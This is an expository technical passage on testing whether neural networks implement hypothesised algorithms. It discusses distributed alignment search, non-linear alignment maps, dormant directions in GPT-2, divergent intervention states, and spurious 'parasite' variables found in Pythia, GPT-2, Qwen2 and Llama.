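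The language-model experiments used sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. The variable was whether the giver was named first or second. The researchers tested four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and swapped half of the coordinates at the middle layer.

When the models had random weights, the RevNet reached an IIA of 100% at all four sizes. After full training, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters could do the task. The RevNet could still align the two smaller models, but less accurately than before training. By this measure, those two models implement the algorithm better with random weights than after training. The researchers tentatively suggest that the states of small models crowd into a few directions late in training, which makes the input harder to recover. That fits an encoder-decoder solution, whose success depends on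 how much of the input the map can recover from the state, not on whether the model can do the task.

They also followed the largest model through its training, where it began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A RevNet with eight layers scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, including those before the model had learned anything. One with four layers did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been predicting common words and mostly ignoring the context. RevNets with one or two layers reached 100% only later. Rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

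This last curve is what we would hope to see from a method that describes the model, and it is the paper's best evidence for keeping the map simple. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which the researchers take to mean that a rotation may also learn part of the task. Earlier tests of rotations on other networks with random weights had also given evidence of this.

Low scores from non-linear searches are hard to interpret too. In one search on a random model, the error stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps, then dropped suddenly. Anyone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have reported a failure. The researchers repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model, trained from different random seeds. One version never learned the task. Another learned it, but even the RevNet couldn't align it, which the researchers attributed to a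 poorly tuned search.

### Variables that rotations miss

Some networks store variables in ways that no direction captures, which is an objection to solving these problems by allowing only rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, trained to repeat what they had read. These networks encode a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's order of magnitude. The researchers who found this called it an "onion" representation because the positions are nested like layers.

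A simplified version with two symbols and two positions shows why this is a problem for DAS. The first symbol adds 1 along its own direction, and the second adds 0.1.

| Sequence | Amount along A | Amount along B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| A B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B A | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B B | 0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |

The two amounts always add up to 1.1, so only their difference is informative, and it encodes both symbols. Suppose the base is A B and the source is B A. Swapping in the source's first symbol should give B B, with a difference of −1.1. But copying the source's difference gives −0.9, which is B A, because it copies the second symbol too. A non-linear map can separate the two symbols. The sign of the difference gives the first symbol, and its size shows whether the second symbol matches the first (1.1) or not (0.9). If we allowed only rotations, we would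 wrongly conclude that the network has no separate variable for the first symbol.

It is less clear how often this happens in large models. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Such models represent weekdays and months as points on circles, but these aren't counterexamples, because a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate a plane. More recently, Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, reported an intervention on two language models that largely failed when the map had to be linear but worked, mainly at the middle layers, when the map could be non-linear.

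Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear encoding is strong enough to justify non-linear maps, despite the risk that such a map will fit any algorithm. They also found that restricting the search to linear maps doesn't exclude spurious variables. The competition on the *MIB* benchmark gives non-linear maps some practical support, because the entries that beat plain DAS had added a non-linear step to its training. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* notes that the private test set for the task about who receives something contains names and objects that don't occur in the public data. A map that had learned the answer name by name would fail on that set.

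### How much freedom to allow

Interpretability researchers have had the same argument about probes. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute a variable from any state that preserves the input, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network. To address this, researchers proposed comparing the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against the probe's complexity, and penalizing probes that take longer to describe. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the field never settled the argument, and alignment maps have now reopened it.

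Suppose a rotation scores 90% for a hypothesis and a two-layer RevNet scores 100%. The extra ten points could come from a part of the variable that the network being studied stores non-linearly, or from a part that the RevNet computes itself. Plotting score against complexity displays the trade-off but doesn't show which explanation is right. IIA also can't easily settle how networks store variables in general, because choosing a class of map already assumes an answer.

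The researchers are similarly uncertain about their own results. In the language-model experiment, the rotations' scores followed the model's accuracy, but the eight-layer RevNet's scores didn't. They say this inclines them to think the variable is stored linearly, though they couldn't turn that intuition into an argument. They advise using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect a linear code, and otherwise reporting how the score changes with the map's complexity.

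Comparing a trained model's score with its score under random weights is more informative than considering the alignment map's complexity alone. On the sentences about giving, the eight-layer RevNet scored about 100% both before and after the model was trained, so its score isn't evidence of what the model learned. With rotations, the scores before and after training differed greatly. This shows that the rotation score depends on training, but it doesn't prove that the rotation found a variable the model uses.

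### Control without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger version of an argument made by Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Putnam and Searle argued that if we may match physical states to computational states however we like, almost any object implements almost any computation, and the claim that a brain computes something becomes trivial. David Chalmers replied that separate parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the object, and that the match must also hold under conditions that did not occur. Interchange interventions test this kind of requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider the theorem stronger because it shows that the claim can be trivial even when the causal requirements are met.

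They accept the conclusion, as they did for M\*, because a map that makes every swap succeed lets us control the network in the high-level model's terms. They suggest reading the proof as a method for constructing such controls. Excluding the strange maps would require a criterion other than control, such as a theory of which parts of a system are natural or of what gives an internal state its meaning.

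They add that, as with the lookup table, a true claim of implementation may explain little. We want to predict what the network will do with untried inputs, how it will change with further training, and how it will handle a task with vague boundaries. A map that has little to do with how the network works gives no basis for such predictions. They think this may be a reason to prefer linear maps, but expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task.

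This reply is right about control, but the control is limited. In the theorem's construction, the map must already contain the algorithm's answer before it can choose a state to write. Anyone who has found a state that makes the network output 1 can write that state without referring to equality. The four-bit map does somewhat better because it writes the state of a real input, but it controls only the outputs included in the test. To change the first equality while keeping a₁, it has to flip a₂. If the network also output a₂, the high-level model would predict the base's value, 1, but the network would output 0.

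The test with new names supports the part about generalisation, since the RevNet failed it on the random Pythia model and passed it on the trained one. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that the strange maps proved strikingly hard to learn, even with reversible networks of several layers. That is true of the first-object hypothesis, but not of the two equalities, the six-object task or the sentences about giving, where training found maps that fit networks with random weights or the wrong algorithm.

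The results on small networks also show that success on new inputs doesn't establish whether the map or the network compares the objects, only that the two together generalise. The objects are lists of random numbers, so practically every object in the test data was new. RevNets still scored over 80% on random networks and gave both algorithms nearly perfect scores in the six-object task. The RevNet had probably learned to compare objects in general, which also works on new objects, whereas on the random language model it had learned name by name.

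The example of the child who sorts shapes and faces suggests a stricter test, because the new problem uses arrows, which did not appear in the original one. For a network, this would mean fitting the map on one kind of object and testing it on another that the network handles equally well. The swaps should still work if the network does the comparing, but they should fail if the map does it, even though the network's own answers remain correct.

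## Swaps along directions the network does not normally use

Restricting the search to rotations limits how much of the answer the alignment map can compute, but a rotation can still pick out a misleading direction. Some directions in a network's internal state vary with the variable but have no effect on the output. Others, called dormant, hardly vary on ordinary inputs but affect the output when an intervention changes them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction halfway between one of each kind can pass a swap test even though the network uses neither to do the task.

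### A swap along the diagonal

Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x,\quad h_2 = 0,\quad h_3 = x,\qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output does not depend on the first unit. The second unit is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it weren't. The input affects the output through the third unit.

With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the first two units are (1, 0) for the base and (5, 0) for the source. Swapping the first unit gives (5, 0), which leaves the output at 1. Swapping the second changes nothing, because it is 0 in both. Swapping along the diagonal, the direction in which both units rise equally, replaces the sum of the two units with the source's sum, 5, and keeps the base's difference, 1. The result is (3, 2). The third unit still holds 1, so the network outputs 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it should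 if the diagonal held x.

The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so the diagonal gets an IIA of 100%. The base and source differ in the first unit, and the swap adds half of that difference to the second unit, which changes the output. For a direction at an angle α to the first unit, the share added is sin α cos α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search that rewards a strong effect should therefore mix the two directions about equally.

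### The name task in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, where the answer is the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that four attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to find the other name and copy it. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

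Layer 8 also has an MLP between the two groups of heads, but it contributes little to the task, according to the earlier work. Its 3,072 hidden neurons produce only 768 output numbers, so there are at least 2,304 independent directions along which changing the neurons has no effect on anything later in the network.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden neurons and, separately, one in the residual stream after layer 8. In each test pair, base and source had the same two names in opposite order, so a successful swap makes the model answer with the repeated name. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that did not appear in training. They then removed the part of each learned direction that later computation ignores, and repeated the swaps.

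In the table, "shift" is the percentage fall in the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured in log-odds. A shift of 0% means no change, and a shift above 100% means the model on average prefers the wrong name. "Flipped" is the share of answers that changed as predicted, which is the IIA.

| What the swap copies | MLP: shift | MLP: flipped | Residual stream: shift | Residual stream: flipped |
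|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Ignored part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Later layers use every direction in the residual stream at least slightly, so the "ignored part" there is only the part that the three main name-copying heads don't read.

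In the MLP, the ignored part has no effect by itself, but removing it cuts the shift from 46.7% to 13.5%. Like the first unit in the small network, it differs between the sentences, and the swap turns that difference into a change along the rest of the direction. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that the theory predicts. Without a swap, the MLP's contribution to the residual stream depends only weakly on the order of the names, but the swap makes that dependence strong.

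The residual-stream direction behaves differently, since most of its effect survives the removal. It also points in nearly the same direction as the one to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. (Two random directions of that size would have a similarity of about 0.03, and identical ones 1.)

Using more directions didn't fix the problem in the MLP. With 100 directions the shift was 62%, but it fell to 17% when the researchers separated the ignored parts from the rest so that the swap could no longer link them. They also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the change in its output to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect, so the direction seems to depend more on the MLP's position in the network than on what the MLP has learned.

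Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's input is the residual stream, so its neurons vary with the signal even if the MLP does nothing useful with it. And because the MLP has far more neurons than outputs, some combination of neurons can usually push the residual stream in the direction the later component reads.

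### Recalling and editing facts

The second experiment used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, the researchers used DAS to look for one direction in an MLP along which a swap would change the answer. For example, copying the value along that direction from a sentence about the Colosseum should make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Rome. These swaps often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the ignored part of the direction. Swapping the MLP's whole state did almost nothing.

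In the conference version of the paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the difference between the MLP's states for the two facts in a pair had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the ignored part of the learned direction and about 0.4 with the rest. So the part that can affect the answer was not completely dormant, but it varied much less than the ignored part.

This result may explain why other researchers found that ROME, a method that edits a single fact by making a small change to one MLP's output weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit is close to an intervention along one direction in the MLP, which loses nearly all its effect without the ignored part of that direction. An edit can therefore work by creating a new route to the answer. That is enough if the aim is to change the model,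 but it doesn't show that the layer held the old fact.

### Can a good explanation fail the same test?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, objected to the word "illusion". They pointed out that removing the part of a direction that later layers ignore can also eliminate most of its effect even when everyone would accept the direction.

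Their example is the third unit of the small network, which does carry x to the output. Lowering $h_2$ by 1 and raising $h_3$ by 2 leaves the output unchanged, since 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0, so the output ignores changes in that direction. The third unit's direction overlaps with the ignored one, and removing the overlap leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, a swap along that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. More generally, a network's inputs determine the directions in which its states vary, and those directions need not be perpendicular to the ones that later layers ignore.

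However, the 20% figure depends on whether the remaining vector is rescaled. The reply leaves it at a length of only 0.45, whereas the experiments on GPT-2 rescaled such vectors to a length of 1. With rescaling, the swap gives 5 again. The reply says in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. The diagonal also gives 5 with rescaling and gives 2.6 without it, so neither version of the test shows that the third unit is a better site than the diagonal.

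There may be no fact for the test to find in this network, because its output can also be written as

$$y = (h_1 + h_2) + (h_2 - h_1 + h_3).$$

On every ordinary input, the first bracket equals x and the second equals 0, so in this description the diagonal carries the input and the direction in the second bracket is dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that such a change of coordinates reverses the roles. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which can be read in two ways as copying x.

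The GPT-2 case is less ambiguous because a similar redescription would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues argue that these components do different jobs and shouldn't be merged. The whole-state swap is also strong evidence. It gives the MLP exactly the state it has when the names are in the other order, but the answer doesn't move in the predicted direction. Swapping along the learned direction therefore makes the MLP write something it writes for neither sentence.

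The researchers consider it possible but unlikely that the MLP contains two opposing signals about the names, which normally cancel, and that the swap changes only one of them. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare, whereas their argument implies that every MLP along the route should have a direction of this kind, and they found one even with random weights.

Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from the two experiments. GPT-2 gets about 92% of the name task right, so they would read an IIA of 4% as a failure to find anything. In their own run, they got an IIA of 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP, as one would want from a score meant to locate the variable. They added that the log-odds measure can exaggerate an effect. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by 50%, though the model's behaviour has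 hardly changed.

The swap had a substantial effect in the experiment but rarely changed the answer. Before the swap, the model preferred the right name by about 27 to 1 on average, and a shift of 46.7% would leave it at roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues think the difference between shifting the preference and changing the answer matters because several components carry the signal, so a swap at one of them might not flip the answer even if that component were important.

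The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and scored on the same pair, so it only had to make the model return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues expect such directions to fail on other facts. Atticus Geiger, who had helped develop DAS, joined as an author of the conference version, which says that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

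Neither experiment shows a dormant direction in a language model that gets a high IIA on unseen pairs, because IIA was low in the name task and the successful swaps in the factual-recall task were not tested on unseen pairs. The experiments do show that a swap can act through a route that the network uses on neither input. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported case of this as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. That is reasonable if the question is how we can control the network, but it doesn't tell us how the network normally does the task. A search can also cause this kind of failure without a dormant direction, by linking two unrelated directions that are both normally active.

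### Natural values in an unnatural combination

An interchange intervention can produce an unrealistic state even though every value it copies comes from a real input, because the copied value may never occur together with the values that the base keeps. In the diagonal swap, the sum of the first two units was 5 and their difference was 1. Each value occurs on ordinary inputs, but on those inputs the sum and the difference are always equal.

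Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call a state divergent if it lies outside the range of states that the network normally produces. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), both on the edge. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre.

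They prove that swapping every possible set of coordinates stays within the natural states only if every combination of natural coordinate values is itself natural. If the natural states form a convex shape, one without dents or holes, they meet this condition only if the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In DAS, these are the axes of the rotated coordinates. Variables that are correlated in the data can break the condition. If large values of one always occur with large values of another, swapping only one of them can pair a large value with a small one, which never happens in the data.

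To see how common this is in practice, Grant and colleagues measured the Earth Mover's Distance between altered states and natural ones. This is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. As a baseline, they measured the same distance between two sets of natural states.

They tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

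- **Adding an average difference.** This method adds to a state the difference between the average states of two conditions.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** The test replaced each state with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.
- **Boundless DAS.** The test used learned swaps from the earlier study of Alpaca.

All three produced states farther from the natural ones than the baseline. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods or their results invalid, because some divergence is harmless.

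### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a number that is 5 for large inputs and 1 for small ones. Copying the 1 into a run on a large input creates an unnatural combination, but the output doesn't change because the sign is still positive. A researcher may want to create such a state to check that the difference has no effect.

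Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. For example, in the three-unit network, again with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the natural state for an input of 5 is (5, 0, 5).

| Direction of the swap | Resulting state | Output | Distance from (5, 0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 4.0 |
| Diagonal of first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 4.9 |
| Diagonal of first and third units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |

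All three directions have an IIA of 100%, but only the last produces a natural state. The other two states differ from it only in ways that don't affect the output, so they are harmless to the claim that the swap makes the network act as if x were 5. The second row is harmful to a claim about which unit carries x, because the second unit contributes 4 of the 5 in that state but nothing on ordinary inputs. The MLP direction in GPT-2 isn't harmless even to the broader claim, because the swap changes the answer in a way that the MLP's natural state does not.

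Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after the intervention. In one of their examples, a network decides between two classes by the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4.$$

On natural inputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel and the decision depends on $h_3$ and $h_4$. Let the base be (1, 1, 1, 1), where y is 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1), where y is −1. Copying only $h_2$ from the source gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which changes y to −1, the source's class, even though $h_3$ and $h_4$ have not changed. According to the paper, such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

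In a second example, the intervention adds the average difference between the classes instead of swapping values. A hidden unit computes max(0, $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$), which is 0 for every natural state in the example. The intervention changes the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's value to 0.5. This unit alone then makes the network choose class A.

The same altered state can also cause a change that the original test doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. When the context value is 0.5, the altered state still leads to the expected answer, A. When it is 0.9, the altered state leads to C, although no natural state in the example would lead to C at that value. A test run only at 0.5 would show complete success, and testing every possible context isn't feasible for a language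 model.

### Training the swaps to stay natural

Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a second term to the error that DAS minimises. For each swap, they find natural inputs for which the high-level model's variables already have the values that the swap should produce. They average the network's states on those inputs, and penalise the swapped state according to its distance from this average and the angle between the two. The total error is

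$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}} + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}}$ measures how far the output is from the prediction, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$ is the new penalty, and $\epsilon$ sets its weight. In the three-unit network, the penalty would favour the diagonal of the first and third units, which produces exactly the natural state.

They first added the penalty to boundless DAS on the 7-billion-parameter model. The existing dataset contained few suitable natural inputs, so they generated one for each swap. With small values of $\epsilon$, divergence fell and IIA stayed the same or perhaps rose slightly.

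They then used artificial data to test a modified penalty that covers only the coordinates assigned to the variables. The data had ten classes arranged in a two-by-five grid, plus 16 extra dimensions of noise. A small network learned to identify the class. They trained one set of alignment maps only to produce the right outputs and another only to minimise the penalty.

| Training objective | IIA | Divergence along the variables' dimensions |
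|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 99.7% | 0.032 |
| Natural states | 99.88% | 0.007 |

The maps differed in divergence by a factor of more than four, but in IIA by only 0.2 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at IIA would have seen almost no sign that one map produced less natural states. Papers still interpret IIA without this qualification. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, takes a high IIA to mean that the hypothesis is "faithfully implemented".

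The difference mattered more when the researchers moved a map to new classes. They split eight of the ten classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, trained a separate network on each, and tested each map on the other group. The maps trained to produce natural states got a higher IIA. Across 30 training runs, each 0.1 increase in training divergence went with a fall of about 3.4 percentage points in IIA on the new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation. Those runs combined three training objectives, so the correlation doesn't prove that divergence itself caused the lower scores.

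The evidence for better transfer comes only from these small artificial tasks. The penalty also applies equally to harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling which divergence would undermine a given claim. Reducing divergence lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't remove it, because even a slight departure from the natural states may switch on a normally silent unit.

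## Parasite features: a carry digit that the network does not use

A swap can also mislead when every direction involved is normally active. Sutter and colleagues describe maps that link a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output, and they call the resulting variable a parasite feature. The map doesn't have to compute the answer, unlike the map in the theorem for unrestricted maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their main example is the carried 1 in two-digit addition, which *MIB* had proposed as a variable that language models might use.

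### Gender that controls the verb

An English verb agrees with its subject in number ("the key is", "the keys are") but not in gender. Suppose someone claims that a language model follows a made-up rule in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", so that "the woman next to the counter" continues with "are". No competent model does this, so the claim should fail when tested.

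Sutter and colleagues imagine adding one neuron to such a model. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. The same layer also has a direction that controls the number of the verb. Suppose, for illustration, that singular subjects have the value −0.5 along this direction, and that the model writes "are" above 0.2 and "is" below −0.2. The state (gender, number) is then (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman".

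The alignment map can also assign the variable to the diagonal between the two directions. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the states differ by 2 in gender and by 0 in number. A swap along the diagonal adds 1, half of the total difference, to each value. The result is (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are", as the made-up rule predicts. The gender neuron still has no influence on the output, which changes because the swap has turned a difference in gender into a change in number.

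### Reading from one direction and writing to another

A rotation can pass on at most half of the gender difference in this way. If singular subjects had the value −3 instead of −0.5, the same swap would give (0, −2), and the model would still write "is". Other linear maps don't have this limit. For any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the base's state $h_b$ to

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w,$$

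where $h_s$ is the source's state. The swap measures how far the two states differ along $r$, the read direction, and adds that amount of $w$, the write direction. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same. In a general linear map they can differ, as long as $r \cdot w = 1$.

Suppose the map reads gender alone, with $r = (1, 0)$, and writes $w = (1, 3)$. The gender difference is 2, so the swap adds (2, 6) to (−1, −3). This gives (1, 3), and the model outputs "are". If plural subjects normally have the value 3, this is the state for "the women". The model often produces that state, though not for either of these two inputs, so a check for unnatural states could miss the problem.

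Sutter and colleagues turn this into a theorem for variables with two values. If three assumptions hold, some invertible linear map makes the network pass as an implementation of the algorithm:

- **Steering.** There is a steering direction. Pushing the state past a threshold one way produces one output, and pushing it past the opposite threshold produces the other.
- **Discrimination.** There is a discriminative direction. All inputs with one value of the variable lie beyond a threshold on one side, and all inputs with the other value lie beyond it on the other side.
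- **Separation.** The two directions are not parallel, and inputs with the same value lie close enough together along the discriminative direction, relative to the distance of the states from the steering thresholds.

The third assumption ensures that one multiplier works for every pair. If the two directions are at right angles, the multiplier $\lambda$, which is 3 in the example, has to satisfy

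$$\frac{m+t}{2d} < \lambda < \frac{g}{s}.$$

Here $d$ is the discriminative threshold, $t$ is the steering threshold, $m$ is the largest value any state has along the steering direction, $g$ is the smallest distance from a state to a steering threshold, and $s$ is the largest difference between two inputs of the same class along the discriminative direction. The lower limit guarantees that a change of gender carries the state past the threshold, and the upper limit guarantees that small differences between two feminine subjects don't. If the gender neuron varies by 0.1 either way around ±1, then $d$ is about 0.9, $s$ is 0.2, $m$ is 3, $t$ is 0.2 and $g$ is 2.8, so any multiplier between about 1.8 and 14 works.

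A second theorem covers rotations, with stricter conditions because a rotation can't amplify. The discriminative threshold $d$ has to exceed $m + t$, and the spreads within a class along the two directions have to add up to less than $2g$. The first version of the example meets these conditions, since 0.9 is more than 0.7. The second doesn't, since 0.9 is less than 3.2. (The published proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which pushes the output the wrong way. Adding them makes the argument work.)

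For pairs of the same class, both proofs show that the swap leaves the output unchanged. That is the right result only if the network already gives the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs, which the three assumptions don't state. In the gender example, when base and source are both feminine, the made-up rule predicts "are" but the model still writes "is". No map can fix this when base and source are the same sentence, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the example that motivates it. Sutter and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment by training same-gender swaps to change nothing.

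Neuroscientists often fit linear maps between brain recordings and computational models, and they disagree about the same restriction. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, some think arbitrary linear maps may be too permissive, while others think they may be too restrictive.

### A rotation with three extra numbers

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than the rotation in DAS. After the rotation, the map applies an invertible linear step to the first two coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. The swap then replaces only the first coordinate.

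In practice, the linear step only stretched or shrank the plane along two perpendicular axes. This adds three numbers to the search, one angle and two stretch factors, but still lets the read and write directions differ. The example's multiplier of 3 requires stretching one axis about six times as much as the other. For comparison, Sutter and colleagues also trained plain rotations that swapped one direction.

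### The made-up rule in three language models

They first tested the gender rule on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters that handles both gender and number agreement well. All the sentences had singular subjects. They trained each map on 400 pairs of sentences, making the swaps at the last token of the subject, and tested it on 50 new pairs.

The effect was measured in log-odds instead of IIA because many verbs can follow a subject. A score of 0 means that the swap had no effect, and each additional point means that the odds of the predicted verb form over the other form were multiplied by about 2.7. The rotation with the linear step had a strong effect across the layers, with the strongest at layer 4. Plain rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

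The results for two other models, GPT-2 medium and Qwen2-1.5B, show how much this varies. The table gives log-odds scores at selected layers, including the best layer for each map.

| Layer | GPT-2 medium: rotation | GPT-2 medium: with linear step | Qwen2: rotation | Qwen2: with linear step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 | 2.46 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| 11 | 1.56 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 2.83 |
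| 14 | 2.31 | 1.08 | 1.80 | 2.55 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 1.66 | 2.06 |

In Qwen2, the linear step helped at 26 of 28 layers. In GPT-2 medium, the plain rotation did better at most layers. The more flexible map could have copied any rotation by leaving out the linear step, so its lower scores there must come from the training. The rule is nonsense in all three models, so any success is spurious, even with a plain rotation. Ordinary DAS can therefore find parasite features too. At layer 1 of GPT-2 medium, a single rotated direction made the predicted verb form about 12 times as probable relative to the other.

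### The carried digit in Llama

The carried 1 is a more reasonable candidate for a causal variable in addition than gender is for verb number, since people learn to add by carrying. If the network uses the carry, replacing it with 0 should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81.

*MIB* tested this hypothesis on Llama 3.1 8B using DAS with 16 directions. The IIA was 65% at the best layer and 54% on average. Half of the pairs were random, and half were chosen so that the carry differed but most of the problem stayed the same. DAS seemed to find the carry in the middle layers on the chosen pairs. But the tens digit of the answer changes whenever the carry does in those pairs, so *MIB* concludes that DAS probably found the tens digit instead. DAS failed completely on the random pairs. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly, and predicts that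 beating these scores "will require genuine progress".

Sutter and colleagues trained their slightly more flexible map on 34,400 pairs at the last token of the problem and tested it on 1,000 new ones. Its scores were high across the layers, while the plain rotation never aligned the variable reliably. At layer 20, its best layer, IIA was at least 96.6%. Someone looking for the missing carry could easily have reported finding it and explained that rotations had been too restrictive.

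They then kept the same inputs and layer but changed the prediction, so that swapping the carry had to change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9 instead of by 10. Every version scored at least 96.6%. Carrying a digit never changes a sum by any of these amounts, so nine of the ten hypotheses were certainly wrong, yet the search made all ten succeed. A score of 97% is therefore no evidence for the original hypothesis. It doesn't rule that hypothesis out either, because a real carry variable would also pass.

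It isn't clear why Llama has directions that add a constant to its answers. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents sums as positions on several circles, with periods such as 10 and 100. On a circle, the direction of a ten-step move depends on the starting point, so one might not expect a single direction to add ten to every sum.

### Landscape plots

To see how the swaps worked, Sutter and colleagues mapped the plane formed by the two coordinates that go through the linear step. They chose evenly spaced points on the plane, and for each one they took a random test prompt, moved its state to that point without changing its other coordinates, and recorded how the output changed.

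For the carry, the original prompts all lie in a region of the plot where the answer doesn't change. Within that region, problems with a carry and problems without one form two clusters, separated along one diagonal. Moving along the other diagonal takes the state out of the region, to where the answer rises by 10 in one direction and falls by 10 in the other. The swap replaces only the first coordinate, so it moves the state sideways, partly along each diagonal. Because the clusters differ in that coordinate, the swap pushes the state into an area where no original prompt lies. The plot for gender and verb number has the same structure.

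Swapping both coordinates should therefore fail, because it would move the base's state to the source's position in the plane, which is inside the region where the answer doesn't change. In the worked example, giving "the man" both the gender and the number value of "the woman" produces (1, −3), and the model still writes "is". Copying more of the source's state thus removes the effect, much as swapping the MLP's whole state did in GPT-2.

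As a control, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map on actual number agreement between subject and verb. At layer 2, the best layer, it scored 4.3, which makes the predicted verb form about 74 times as probable relative to the other. In this plot, singular subjects fall where the model gives singular verbs a higher probability, and plural subjects fall where it gives plural verbs a higher probability, so one direction can both separate the inputs and steer the output.

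Sutter and colleagues treat the right angle between the two directions as a sign of a parasite feature. But the plots use the map's coordinates, and the linear step can change angles, so directions at right angles in the plot need not be at right angles in the network. A better test is whether the inputs lie in the areas that match their outputs, because stretching the plane doesn't affect this. The control also covers only agreement, with no corresponding plot for an arithmetic variable that a model is known to use.

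### Removing the plane

If Llama used this plane to add, removing it should cause errors. A network without carry information would get the tens digit wrong in a large share of problems, since 45% of problems with random digits involve carrying a 1. Sutter and colleagues removed the plane from the state at layer 20 and then ran the rest of the model.

| What they removed at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
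|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane that the map had found | 98.8% |
| A random plane (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

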